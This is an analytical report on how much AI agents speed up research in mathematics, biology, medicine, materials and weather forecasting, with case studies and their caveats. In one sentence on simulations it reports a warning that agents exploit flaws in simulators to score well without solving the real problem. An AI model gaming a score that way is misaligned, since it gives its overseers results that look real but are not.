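U is the speed-up of the researcher's whole output, β is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI, and g is the speed-up in coding. The exponent σ (sigma) measures how easily extra code can make up for less of everything else. This is Benjamin Jones's model of bottlenecks applied to one person, and a σ of 0.5 corresponds to his θ of −1.

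Suppose a researcher spends half the time coding and σ is 0.5. An 18% cut in coding time, as in the table, makes coding 1.22 times as fast but the researcher only 1.1 times as productive. If AI made coding four times as fast, the researcher would be about 1.8 times as productive. If σ were 2, the same fourfold speed-up would make the researcher 2.5 times as productive. METR does not know which value of σ is right for AI research, so it tries a range.

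### What one agent is worth

An agent's value depends heavily on how much of the job someone has done before the agent starts. In *TasteVal*, the median model run lasted 48 hours (six agent-workdays), and the median expert worked for 67 hours (more than eight working days). The leading models matched the best expert's result, so these times would make an agent-workday worth roughly 1.4 human days. That is at least seven times the value suggested by combining OpenAI's agent hours with the estimates of productivity gains.

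Much of the difference comes from preparation. Jaffe and Sherburn spent about 30 hours building each task, including the data and the scoring. A laboratory that spent 30 hours preparing a problem to save 67 hours of expert work would save a net 37 hours. Ordinary assignments probably take less time to prepare because they need less care than benchmarks, but someone still has to choose the problem and decide what counts as success.

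The choice of human baseline, by contrast, makes the AI systems look weaker. Jaffe and Sherburn compared a model's average run with the best of about three experts, so Opus 5.5 would look better than 2.3 against a typical expert. The agents that had to match a published method faced an even harder comparison, because the method was already known to work.

On a whole project, checking and correcting an agent's work can take as much time as the agent saved. If a report takes an employee 40 hours and correcting an agent's draft takes 25, the agent has saved 15 hours of the employee's time, however long it ran. If finding the errors means repeating the analysis, the agent has saved no time. A thousand agents could therefore do the work of a thousand experts only if people could give them enough well-defined problems and had quick ways to check the answers.

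## Case reports from mathematics, biology and medicine

Mathematics suits automated researchers better than almost any other science. Mathematicians have written down thousands of open problems, an agent needs no laboratory to work on them, and a computer can check a proof. In biology, somebody has to test each answer on cells or animals, and a new medicine then needs years of trials. In all of these fields, agents have produced ideas that experts take seriously, but the time from idea to established result ranges from days to more than a decade.

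### Hundreds of results from one model

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result used roughly as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

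In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the cost of those three hours at between $100 and $1,000. They also report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried. The $100 to $1,000 covers only the successful attempts. There were nearly 11 attempts for each of the 372 results, so if the failed attempts used as much computing power, each result cost between $1,100 and $11,000, which is still cheap compared with a mathematician's salary.

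OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* states that the company began training the model on 28 August, so all of this happened within six weeks. If each full solution would have taken one specialist a year, the model did the equivalent of 234 researcher-years of work in that time. The one-year figure is only an illustration, and it is probably too low for many of these problems, because specialists had tried and failed to solve them for decades.

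One of the strongest results concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line, at ½. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edge. OpenAI's model proved that none lie to the right of 7/8, and by symmetry none lie to the left of 1/8, which rules out a quarter of the strip. The 199-page paper describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for this result, and Leech and colleagues infer that the work took far more than three hours.

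Some of the papers depend on others in the same release, so a mistake in one can spread. A 62-page proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, which shows that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results by the model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of the release because of one sign error, which broke an argument in the first and a construction that the other two needed. By 10 October the company had also repaired 14 others. These 17 are about 2% of the manuscripts. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics.

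### What a computer check covers

None of the three withdrawn papers came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. About 45% of the 722 did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. Lean verifies that a proof proves the formal statement in the code, but someone still has to check that this statement is the theorem in the paper.

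Fermat's Last Theorem is a simple example. It states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless programmer might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. The statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept it as meaningful code but reject any attempted proof. A mistake that instead made the statement much easier to prove than the real theorem would be more dangerous.

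Mathematicians who know Lean can usually spot such slips quickly, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. A system from the company Axiom produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines define the objects in the statement, and the blog's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups among them. The completed proof is strong evidence that the definitions are right, because a wrong list would normally make the theorem false.

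In OpenAI's release, the code for around 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Xena had no reason to think the remaining checks would fail, but nobody had done them yet.

Running the checks can take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the blog's author ran out of memory trying to compile it, then succeeded on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. But checking can also be fast. Leech and colleagues report that someone independently repeated the computer check of OpenAI's result about the zeta function within four days of its release. The result's formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the definition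 of the zeta function from Lean's mathematics library, which leaves little room for a misstated theorem.

When checking is this fast, human understanding becomes the slower step. Thang Luong, who led work on Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion", with AI producing breakthroughs faster than people can review them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that the mathematicians advising OpenAI called its release "the beginning, not the completion". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 could do new things with them, some of practical value. In Benjamin Jones's task model, understanding is one of the tasks still left to people, unless they hand it to AI too.

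### Two tests of Co-Scientist

Co-Scientist is an AI agent from Google DeepMind that directs a group of smaller agents to repeatedly propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. In its best-known test, in 2024, the microbiologist José Penadés of Imperial College London asked it how one family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. His team had spent most of a decade working out the answer and had not yet published it. Within two days Co-Scientist returned five ranked explanations (Google DeepMind, *Conjecture Machines*, 2026). The first matched the team's own, that some superbugs take tails from viruses and use them to enter new host species. Penadés wondered whether someone had broken into his computer, and Google confirmed that it had not had access to his work.

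Co-Scientist had more to start from than this account suggests. The team had published a paper in 2023 on how these genetic elements take tails from viruses, and Penadés gave it to the system. He told *New Scientist* in 2025 that everything "was already published, but in different bits", and that the system had put the bits together. Combining them was useful and had not been obvious to experts in the field, but it is a different skill from finding an explanation that nothing in the literature points to.

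Comparing two days with a decade also overstates the time saved. The team's years included the experiments that established the hypothesis, which Co-Scientist did not do. With the right hypothesis on the first day, the team would have avoided some dead ends, but it would still have had to grow bacteria, show that the tails work as keys and rule out the alternatives. Penadés could recognise the first-ranked answer immediately only because his laboratory had already done this testing.

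In a second case, the answer was unknown in advance. Gary Peltz at Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. He chose two candidates based on his reading and decades of experience, and Co-Scientist chose three. He tested all five on live human liver cells. Neither of his picks helped, while two of Co-Scientist's three blocked fibrosis and also promoted liver cell regeneration.

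This test is fairer because the experts and the agent answered the same question and their picks were tested in the same assay, but it is very small. Two of the five drugs worked, and if the source of a pick made no difference, there would still be a 30% chance that both were among Co-Scientist's three. The result is encouraging for Peltz's search but provides very little evidence on whether agents generally choose better than experts. Liver cells in a dish also lack the immune system, circulation and years of damage of a patient with cirrhosis, so the two drugs remain candidates.

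### A search by 950 agents

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a much larger biological project. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system behind the gene-editing method. If every agent ran the whole time, the search took about 2,500 agent-workdays. The companies' records of their own research fit an exchange rate of one agent-workday to a tenth of a human workday. At that rate, the search equals 250 days of human work, or about a year's work for one researcher. The agents did this work in less than a day because a database search is easy to split into parts.

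CNN's *Anthropic's "Claude-led" CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that as of early October nobody knew what the system did. Its resemblance to CRISPR makes it interesting, but bacteria contain many systems that cut or copy DNA, and few have become tools. To turn this one into a tool, biologists would have to produce the enzymes, find out what they act on and test whether they work in other cells, a process that took about 25 years with CRISPR.

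Credit for the discovery is disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026) that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them.

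The dispute matters for counting researchers as well as for fairness. If biologists at Anthropic pointed the agents at a promising kind of enzyme, much of the scientific judgement was human, and the agents contributed a fast and thorough search. If the agents chose the direction themselves, they also contributed some of that judgement, which is rarer. An outsider would need the full instructions and a record of what the agents examined and rejected to tell which happened.

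### Designing proteins with a general model

OpenAI counted the failures in its protein-design work, which makes the success rate easier to interpret. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used its general-purpose models to design new proteins through reasoning and code. Biologists usually do this with specialised models trained on proteins, and such models still helped here by supplying sequences and choosing candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for each of five targets, and about 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), which summarises a report in *Nature*.

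A success rate of 11% is high enough to be useful. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that makes and tests 20 designs has a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds, and many laboratories can test 20 proteins in a single batch. The rate is no better than that of specialised tools. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo had success rates between 9% and 88% on different targets in 2024. The two systems are hard to compare directly because targets vary so much in difficulty, but the advance is mainly that a general model can do the work of a specialised one.

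Binding is also an early step in developing a protein drug. The drug has to attach to its target strongly enough, change what the target does, survive in the body, avoid harming other tissues and be possible to manufacture. Each requirement needs its own tests, and a design can fail any of them.

### A robot scientist working on yeast

People did or organised the laboratory work in all of these projects, but at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, robots do much of it. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a system that studies brewer's yeast in a closed loop. Researchers give it earlier studies and what biologists know about the yeast's genes and metabolism. The system proposes a hypothesis, recommends an experiment to test it, interprets the measurements and uses them to revise its model of the cell.

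The equipment includes Eve, a robot scientist that the computer scientist Ross King built for drug discovery. His group has now updated Eve with language models and automated reasoning. The group's article in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues) reports previously unknown interactions between chemicals in yeast. One is that the amino acid glutamate strengthens the growth-slowing effect of spermine, a compound found in most cells.

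Yeast is unusually well suited to automated experiments. It grows quickly in small wells, robots can measure its growth by shining light through the wells, and biologists have studied it long enough that much of its biology can be stored on a computer in structured form. Mouse experiments have none of these advantages. The findings are also modest additions to what is known about metabolism. King and his colleague Ievgeniia Tiukova expect such systems to take over routine cycles of hypothesis and test for now, while people set priorities and judge what the results mean.

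### From a laboratory result to a medicine

A drug that works in cells and animals moves on to clinical trials, which have three phases. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in a small group, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests for the first signs of benefit in patients. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or the standard treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and a regulator then reviews the evidence. In *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), the industry group BIO and two partners measured how long each stage took and how many drugs passed it.

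| Stage | Average length | Share of drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 91% |
| All stages | 10.5 years | 7.9% |

Better ideas alone do little to shorten this. Suppose discovery and animal testing take another five years, for a total of 15.5. If agents did both instantly and changed nothing else, a new drug would still take 10.5 years, so development would be about 1.5 times as fast. More agents could produce far more candidates, but each candidate would need its own patients, doctors and money.

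AI could help more by choosing drugs that are more likely to work. Most candidates fail in phase 2, usually because the biological idea behind them was wrong or too weak. If better choices doubled the share that pass phase 2, from 29% to 58%, the number of approved drugs per candidate would also double, even if no trial ran faster.

Early results do not yet show that improvement. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues counted drugs from companies that specialise in AI. Of 24 that had completed phase 1, 21 succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. Of ten that had completed phase 2, four succeeded. With so few drugs, the true phase 2 rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%, so AI might have made no difference or more than doubled the usual rate. The better record in phase 1 is plausible, because software can predict some of the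 chemical properties that make a drug unsafe or hard to absorb. It is harder to predict whether blocking a particular protein will help a patient.

Individual trials since then have had mixed results. AI helped Insilico Medicine choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. In a phase 2a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, 71 patients received either the drug, on one of three dosing schedules, or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest daily dose, taken once a day, could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Only 18 patients received the once-daily high dose, and the two groups' confidence intervals overlap. The trial mainly tested safety, so a larger and longer trial is needed to establish whether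 the drug slows the disease.

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has got further in clinical trials. In December 2025 its owner, Takeda, announced that two phase 3 trials had succeeded, with more than half of the patients on the drug reaching at least a 90% improvement after 16 weeks. Whether the drug counts as an AI discovery depends on how AI is defined, because chemists at Nimbus Therapeutics found the molecule using the software company Schrödinger's simulations of how molecules bind, which rest mostly on physics. Other companies had also already pursued its target, the protein TYK2. The case is good evidence that computation can produce a better molecule for a known target, but weaker evidence that AI can find new biology.

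Recursion's drug REC-994 was an unsuccessful test of new biology. The company used machine learning on images of cells to find an existing compound that might treat cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease of blood vessels in the brain. Brain scans from the first year of a phase 2 trial showed hints of benefit, but longer follow-up did not confirm them, and Recursion stopped the programme in May 2025.

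All three projects began years before the agents of 2026 existed, so current trial results cannot show whether those agents are good at finding medicines. A drug that agents propose now and that enters phase 1 at the end of 2026 would, at the average pace, complete phase 3 in 2036.

### The validation bottleneck

In its July 2026 essay, which draws on interviews with ten of its researchers and engineers, Google DeepMind divides research into having ideas, finding the best candidate solution and validating it. Agents have made the first two much easier. Google DeepMind calls the agents "conjecture machines", after the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances through conjectures and refutations. Outside mathematics and computing, refuting a conjecture still takes laboratories, materials and time, so the gap between what agents propose and what people can test is growing in most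 disciplines.

DeepMind's agent AlphaEvolve generates many candidate programs, scores them and builds the next generation from the best. When the score measures what people want, such as the speed of an algorithm, the highest-scoring program is itself the result. For a new catalyst, the score is only a prediction, so even with automated search, a chemist still has to make the material and test it.

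The value of extra agents then depends on how well they choose which hypotheses to test. For example, a laboratory might be able to test ten hypotheses a month, of which one usually proves right. If agents supply a thousand hypotheses of the same quality, the laboratory still confirms one a month. If the agents rank them well enough for three of the top ten to be right, it confirms three. Even with perfect ranking, it could confirm at most ten a month unless it expanded or each test became quicker.

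Good ranking requires an agent to estimate how likely it is to be wrong. Biologists value AlphaFold partly because it reports its confidence in each part of a predicted protein structure, so they can judge when to rely on the prediction and when to use another method. Nobody has yet achieved the same for open-ended scientific reasoning. Slow tests make it harder because, as *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out, the feedback agents could learn from in biomedicine is sparse, late and noisy. DeepMind's researchers also see a conflict between accuracy and originality, since agents tuned for caution stay closer to what scientists already know, while agents tuned for novelty make more mistakes.

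Small mistakes can do a lot of damage in long projects. In *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, Mukherjee (2026) asks what happens when an agent bases its next decision on its own wrong answer. His example starts with a chemistry agent checking whether a molecule has known side effects on the liver and bile ducts. If each step depends on the last and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time, it gets all 20 steps of a chain right only 67% of the time. Finding the error may take an expert, whose time is often scarcer than laboratory time.

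DeepMind recommends that governments open existing public laboratories to researchers who want to test computational predictions, and that they invest in automated ones. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million into a national network of such laboratories. DeepMind has built a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London and pays some outside scientists to test hypotheses from its agents. It would benefit if governments followed its advice, because more testing capacity makes its agents more valuable. But it also acknowledges that robotic laboratories are expensive, still early in development and suited to only some fields, and that automation doesn't make cells grow faster.

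### The missing count of failures

OpenAI's October release is unusual because the company said how many problems it had tried. Its August release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, presented ten solutions found for a total of roughly $2,000 in tokens, or $200 each. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mastodon, passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems. If that is right and each failure also cost $200, each solution actually cost $10,000, 50 times as much.

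Even a known success rate is hard to interpret when the company chooses the problems. The rate was a rumoured 2% in August, 9% in October and 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement, but these figures don't form a trend because the problems differed each time. The day after the October release, cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that outsiders knew nothing about its failure rate or procedure. He overstated the first point, given the 4,000 attempts, but had a good case on the second, because OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten results. This makes it hard to tell how much people contributed to the rest.

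Biology reports include even less information about failed attempts. DeepMind's essay describes two successes for Co-Scientist, but not how many laboratories asked it a question and got nothing useful. The university's account of the Chalmers robot doesn't include how many hypotheses failed. Anthropic's enzyme search might be the only one the company ran or the best of fifty. If it was the best of fifty, the discovery would have taken 125,000 agent-workdays instead of 2,500. Without the number of failed attempts, nobody can convert these successes into a number of effective researchers, because the same success could come from a very productive system or a very lucky one.

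One remedy is to choose the problems before anyone knows the answers. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that a stable set of unsolved problems gives AI mathematics a "denominator", a fixed total against which to count successes. The First Proof challenge uses ten research problems that its organisers keep unpublished until the test. Aletheia solved six of the first ten in February 2026, and the best system got six or seven of the next ten right, according to Howlett's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026). Ten problems are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, but a fixed set shows the failures as well as the successes.

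Medicine has had a similar rule since 2007, when American law began requiring companies to register most drug trials after phase 1 and report the results, because companies had tended to publish the trials that went well. Biologists who use agents could likewise list the hypotheses an agent proposes before testing them. Zitnik suggests that the AI keep a record linking every experimental result to the hypothesis behind it. Publishing such a record would reveal a laboratory's failures along with its discoveries and would take little extra work.

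## Case reports from materials and climate research

Before a new material for a battery or a solar panel can be sold, someone has to think of a compound worth making, make it, find out whether it is useful, and work out how to manufacture it cheaply by the tonne. AI has made the first of these steps many times faster, and robots have begun to speed up the second. There is much less evidence of faster progress in the later steps, which include years of durability tests and building factories.

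### Predicting new crystals

The best-known attempt to speed up the first stage is GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicts which crystals are stable. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) announced the system. A crystal counts as stable if no combination of other known compounds made from the same elements has lower energy. Chemists can estimate these energies with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation that takes a lot of computing power.

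*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner et al., 2023) describes how GNoME reduces the computation needed to find stable crystals. The system swaps elements in known crystals to create more than a billion candidates, and a neural network estimates which are likely to be stable. Density functional theory (DFT) calculations then check the most promising, and the results become training data for the next round. Over six rounds, the share of checked candidates that proved stable rose from less than 6% to more than 80%.

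GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with everything in earlier databases. When the new structures were also compared with each other, 381,000 remained stable, raising the total number of known stable crystals from 48,000 to 421,000. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. This supports the accuracy of the predictions, but it doesn't show that GNoME sped anything up, because those laboratories didn't use it.

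Chemists objected that many of the other predictions were neither new nor realistic. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, give the example of a predicted compound of terbium, samarium, selenium and oxygen, in which the terbium and samarium atoms occupy separate, regularly repeating positions. The two metals have the same charge and almost the same size, so at furnace temperatures they would almost certainly mix at random. The mixed version has the same structure as a known lanthanum compound. DFT does not predict the mixing because it calculates energies at absolute zero, where no heat disturbs the atoms.

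Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random from the list of stable structures and found a known counterpart for each. Nearly 42,000 entries, about 11% of the list, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, so few people could use them. Cheetham and Seshadri still thought the overall compositions were credible and the method was sound.

Google DeepMind told 404 Media for *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* that it stood by all the claims in its paper. It pointed out that scientists had already made hundreds of the predicted crystals, and said it had deliberately put new elements into known structures. That is a reasonable way to look for better versions of a useful compound, but it does not support the company's claim that the discovery was "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge", since a long list of close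 variants contains much less knowledge than its length suggests.

Later work supports the objection about mixed atoms. *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) examined 23 GNoME entries that had failed a plausibility check and contained pairs of similar elements, and calculated the effect of swapping the atoms. In 18 of them, the swaps took so little energy that the arrangements would be interchangeable below room temperature. This was true of none of the ten crystals from experiments. Because the 23 entries were selected partly for failing the check, 18 out of 23 is not an error rate for the whole database. In *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database*, Cavignac, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) predict that more than 80% of all GNoME compounds would have some of their elements mixed at random.

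A mixed crystal can still be useful, and chemists often mix elements to tune a material. But the crystal may be a known material under a new formula. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) describes another model, which classified 92,310 of 554,054 GNoME structures (17%) as ones chemists could probably make. That model can't handle mixed crystals either, so its figure is also rough.

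Prediction has kept improving. For Alexandria, an open database, Cavignac and colleagues generated 119 million candidates with one AI model, filtered them with two others and checked the best with DFT. This added 74,000 stable materials. In their benchmark, 15% of the candidates that reached the DFT stage were stable, compared with 0.8% when they swapped elements in known crystals and checked a random sample. The same amount of DFT therefore yields about 19 times as many stable crystals. The expected share of mixed crystals, 37% to 43%, is close to the share in experimental databases.

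### The A-Lab and its correction

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) appeared in *Nature* on the same day as the GNoME paper and covers the next stage, synthesis. It describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, a self-driving laboratory in which software chooses experiments, robots run them and the results guide the next choice. Language models trained on the scientific literature suggest recipes. Robots mix the powders, heat them in furnaces and scan the products with X-rays. Software then compares each scan with the pattern expected from the target compound. If less than half of the product is the target, the software proposes another recipe.

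The original paper reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reviewed all 43 claimed products, including two more made with human help, and concluded that none was new. In most cases the software had misidentified the product. Often the X-ray scan fitted a mixture of known compounds at least as well as the claimed compound. About two thirds of the products were probably known materials with randomly mixed atoms, which can be hard to distinguish by X-ray from the ordered versions the database had predicted.

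About two years after the original paper, Szymanski and colleagues published an *Author Correction*. They wrote that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's software and not necessarily new to science. After re-analysing the scans by hand, they confirmed 36 successes and classed four as inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, leaving 36 successes out of 57 targets (63%).

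The correction resolves the dispute over novelty in the critics' favour, but part of the dispute over identification remains open. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered compound or a partly mixed version. Leeman and colleagues consider that difference decisive when only the ordering makes the compound new. The method in *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance help navigate in the materials space* took seconds to find close matches for all 43 products in a database of known crystals, so such a check could have caught much of the problem.

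The experiment still has value as a test of robotic synthesis. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes, about 21 a day, and 30% of them produced their target. It failed to make 17 targets, 11 of them because of slow reactions. When people reground some of the failed samples and heated them to higher temperatures, two more targets formed. These steps are routine for a chemist, but the A-Lab's software could not choose them.

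The same confusion has affected MatterGen, a newer kind of system from Microsoft that generates crystals directly. The review *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) reports that a later analysis reinterpreted MatterGen's test compound as a known mixed material, although the MatterGen team had tried to screen out such cases.

### Faster laboratories and easier simulations

The A-Lab now runs cycles of experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026). An earlier laboratory robot, described by Nolan of the OECD, ran 100,000 experiments a year and could do five years' worth of a chemist's experiments in two weeks, about 130 times as fast. These figures apply only to the steps the robots carry out. If making and scanning samples were a third of the tasks in a project and became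 100 times faster, progress in Benjamin Jones's model, with θ at −1, would be only about twice as fast.

Robots also need people when something goes wrong. If a rack jams or a powder runs out at night, the A-Lab messages a graduate student, who can look through the cameras and try to fix the problem remotely. Most self-driving laboratories cannot detect and correct their robots' errors as they happen, according to *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (2026), which proposes a camera system for doing so. R&D World describes a test of AutoLabs, which turns a chemist's written request into instructions for a robot. The software loaded its instructions correctly for the four simplest of five experiments, but the robot could fully carry out only two. These reports don't include error rates per thousand experiments, which a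 laboratory would need to work out how many robots one person could supervise.

AI agents have also begun to run simulations, which chemists use to decide what is worth making. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (August 2026) describes a team of agents that calculates how materials stretch, vibrate and melt. One agent builds the crystal, another finds a suitable formula for the forces between atoms, and others write the input files, submit the job to a supercomputer, fix errors and analyse the results. Vriza, Kornu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agentic AI framework for end-to-end atomistic simulations*, tested the team on six materials, including gold, silicon and a nickel–copper alloy. For five of them, the agents' values for crystal dimensions and binding energy were identical to a human expert's. For the sixth, a gold–copper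 alloy, the dimensions differed by 0.2%.

The match is limited evidence of the agents' ability, because the human expert used the crystal structure and force formula that the agents had picked. Vriza and colleagues say that the choice of formula affects the results more than anything else and still needs a scientist's judgement. The comparison therefore shows that the agents can operate the software reliably, which helps chemists who never learned to use it. Argonne National Laboratory's *AI agents assisted end-to-end materials simulations* presents help for novices as the main benefit. Such help could increase the effective number of researchers even if no agent does research on its own, since laboratory chemists would no longer have to wait for a specialist.

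Agents can also reduce the number of simulations that a project needs. In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Large Language Model Reasoning for Autonomous Functional Materials Discovery*, Rothfarb, Davis and colleagues (2025) report a reduction of up to 90% compared with trial and error. That baseline is weak because a competent chemist doesn't choose at random. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) warn that agents are good at finding flaws in a simulator that let them score well without solving the real problem. They recommend using simulations to filter ideas before physical tests, not to replace them.

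In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy is to combine its supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories into one platform. The order gave the department 270 days, until August 2026, to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific challenge. The department's stated goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, or about 7% growth a year. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, research productivity in the United States has been halving every 13 years, so meeting the goal would reverse a long decline. The result will depend heavily on the measure used, since the number of predicted crystals has already far more than doubled without a comparable rise in the number of useful materials.

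### The study that MIT disowned

For a few months, one paper seemed to show that AI led to more products as well as more predictions. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) claimed to study 1,018 scientists at a large American company that had introduced an AI materials-discovery tool to its research teams in random order. It claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that 17% more new products followed. It also claimed that the best scientists nearly doubled their output because they could tell which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing, while the bottom third gained little.

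The paper spread quickly. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, two of MIT's leading economists praised it, *The Economist* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered it, and the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress cited it. After people raised concerns about its integrity, MIT, where Toner-Rodgers had been a doctoral student, carried out a confidential review. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT concluded that the paper "should be withdrawn from public discourse". The university said it had "no confidence in the veracity of the research" and asked for the paper's removal from the website that hosted it. Because the review was confidential, outsiders don't know its exact findings.

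None of the paper's numbers can be used even as a rough estimate. This is an unusually large loss because the random rollout the study claimed would have separated the effect of AI from the skill of the people who chose to use it. Following the same scientists from discoveries to patents to products would also have shown how much of an early gain survives the later stages. GNoME, the A-Lab and Argonne's agents each provide evidence about a single stage, and none compares companies or teams with and without AI over several years. Nobody has credibly measured AI's effect at that scale, but the paper's withdrawal doesn't show that there is no effect.

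The claim about skilled scientists fits the trouble with GNoME's long list, but that is not enough reason to keep it. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, argue on other grounds that predictions become real materials only when people combine AI with deep chemical knowledge. But their argument is about chemistry and the scarcity of data, and it cannot replace a measurement of how much expertise helps.

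### Weather forecasts and climate models

Climate research includes four very different kinds of work: modelling the weather and climate, finding materials for batteries and carbon capture, developing fusion and the electricity grid, and deploying equipment that already exists. AI has made its best-documented gains in weather forecasting, where national weather services now use it every day.

A traditional weather forecast starts from the current state of the atmosphere and solves the equations of physics on a grid, step by step. An AI model instead learns from decades of past weather how one state usually leads to the next. Google DeepMind's GenCast was one of the first to beat the leading physical system at estimating the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price et al., 2024) compared the two on 1,320 combinations of weather variable,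 altitude and lead time. GenCast was more accurate on 97% of them and produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one chip.

AI weather models have also performed well in operational use. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put its first AI model into service in February 2025 and in July added a version that produces a range of forecasts. It reported that the AI models outperformed its physical models on some measures, by 20% at most, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast, though they ran on a coarser grid.

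In December 2025 the American weather agency, NOAA, introduced its own AI forecasting models. The main one uses 0.3% of the computing power of its physics-based equivalent. According to the agency, its AI system for producing a range of forecasts is useful 18 to 24 hours further ahead than the physics-based version. Physics-based forecasting has gained about one day of useful range per decade, so this improvement is close to a decade of ordinary progress. However, NOAA's physics-based system had been weaker than the European one, which made it easier to beat. The first version of the main AI model also predicted hurricane strength less well than the physics-based model did.

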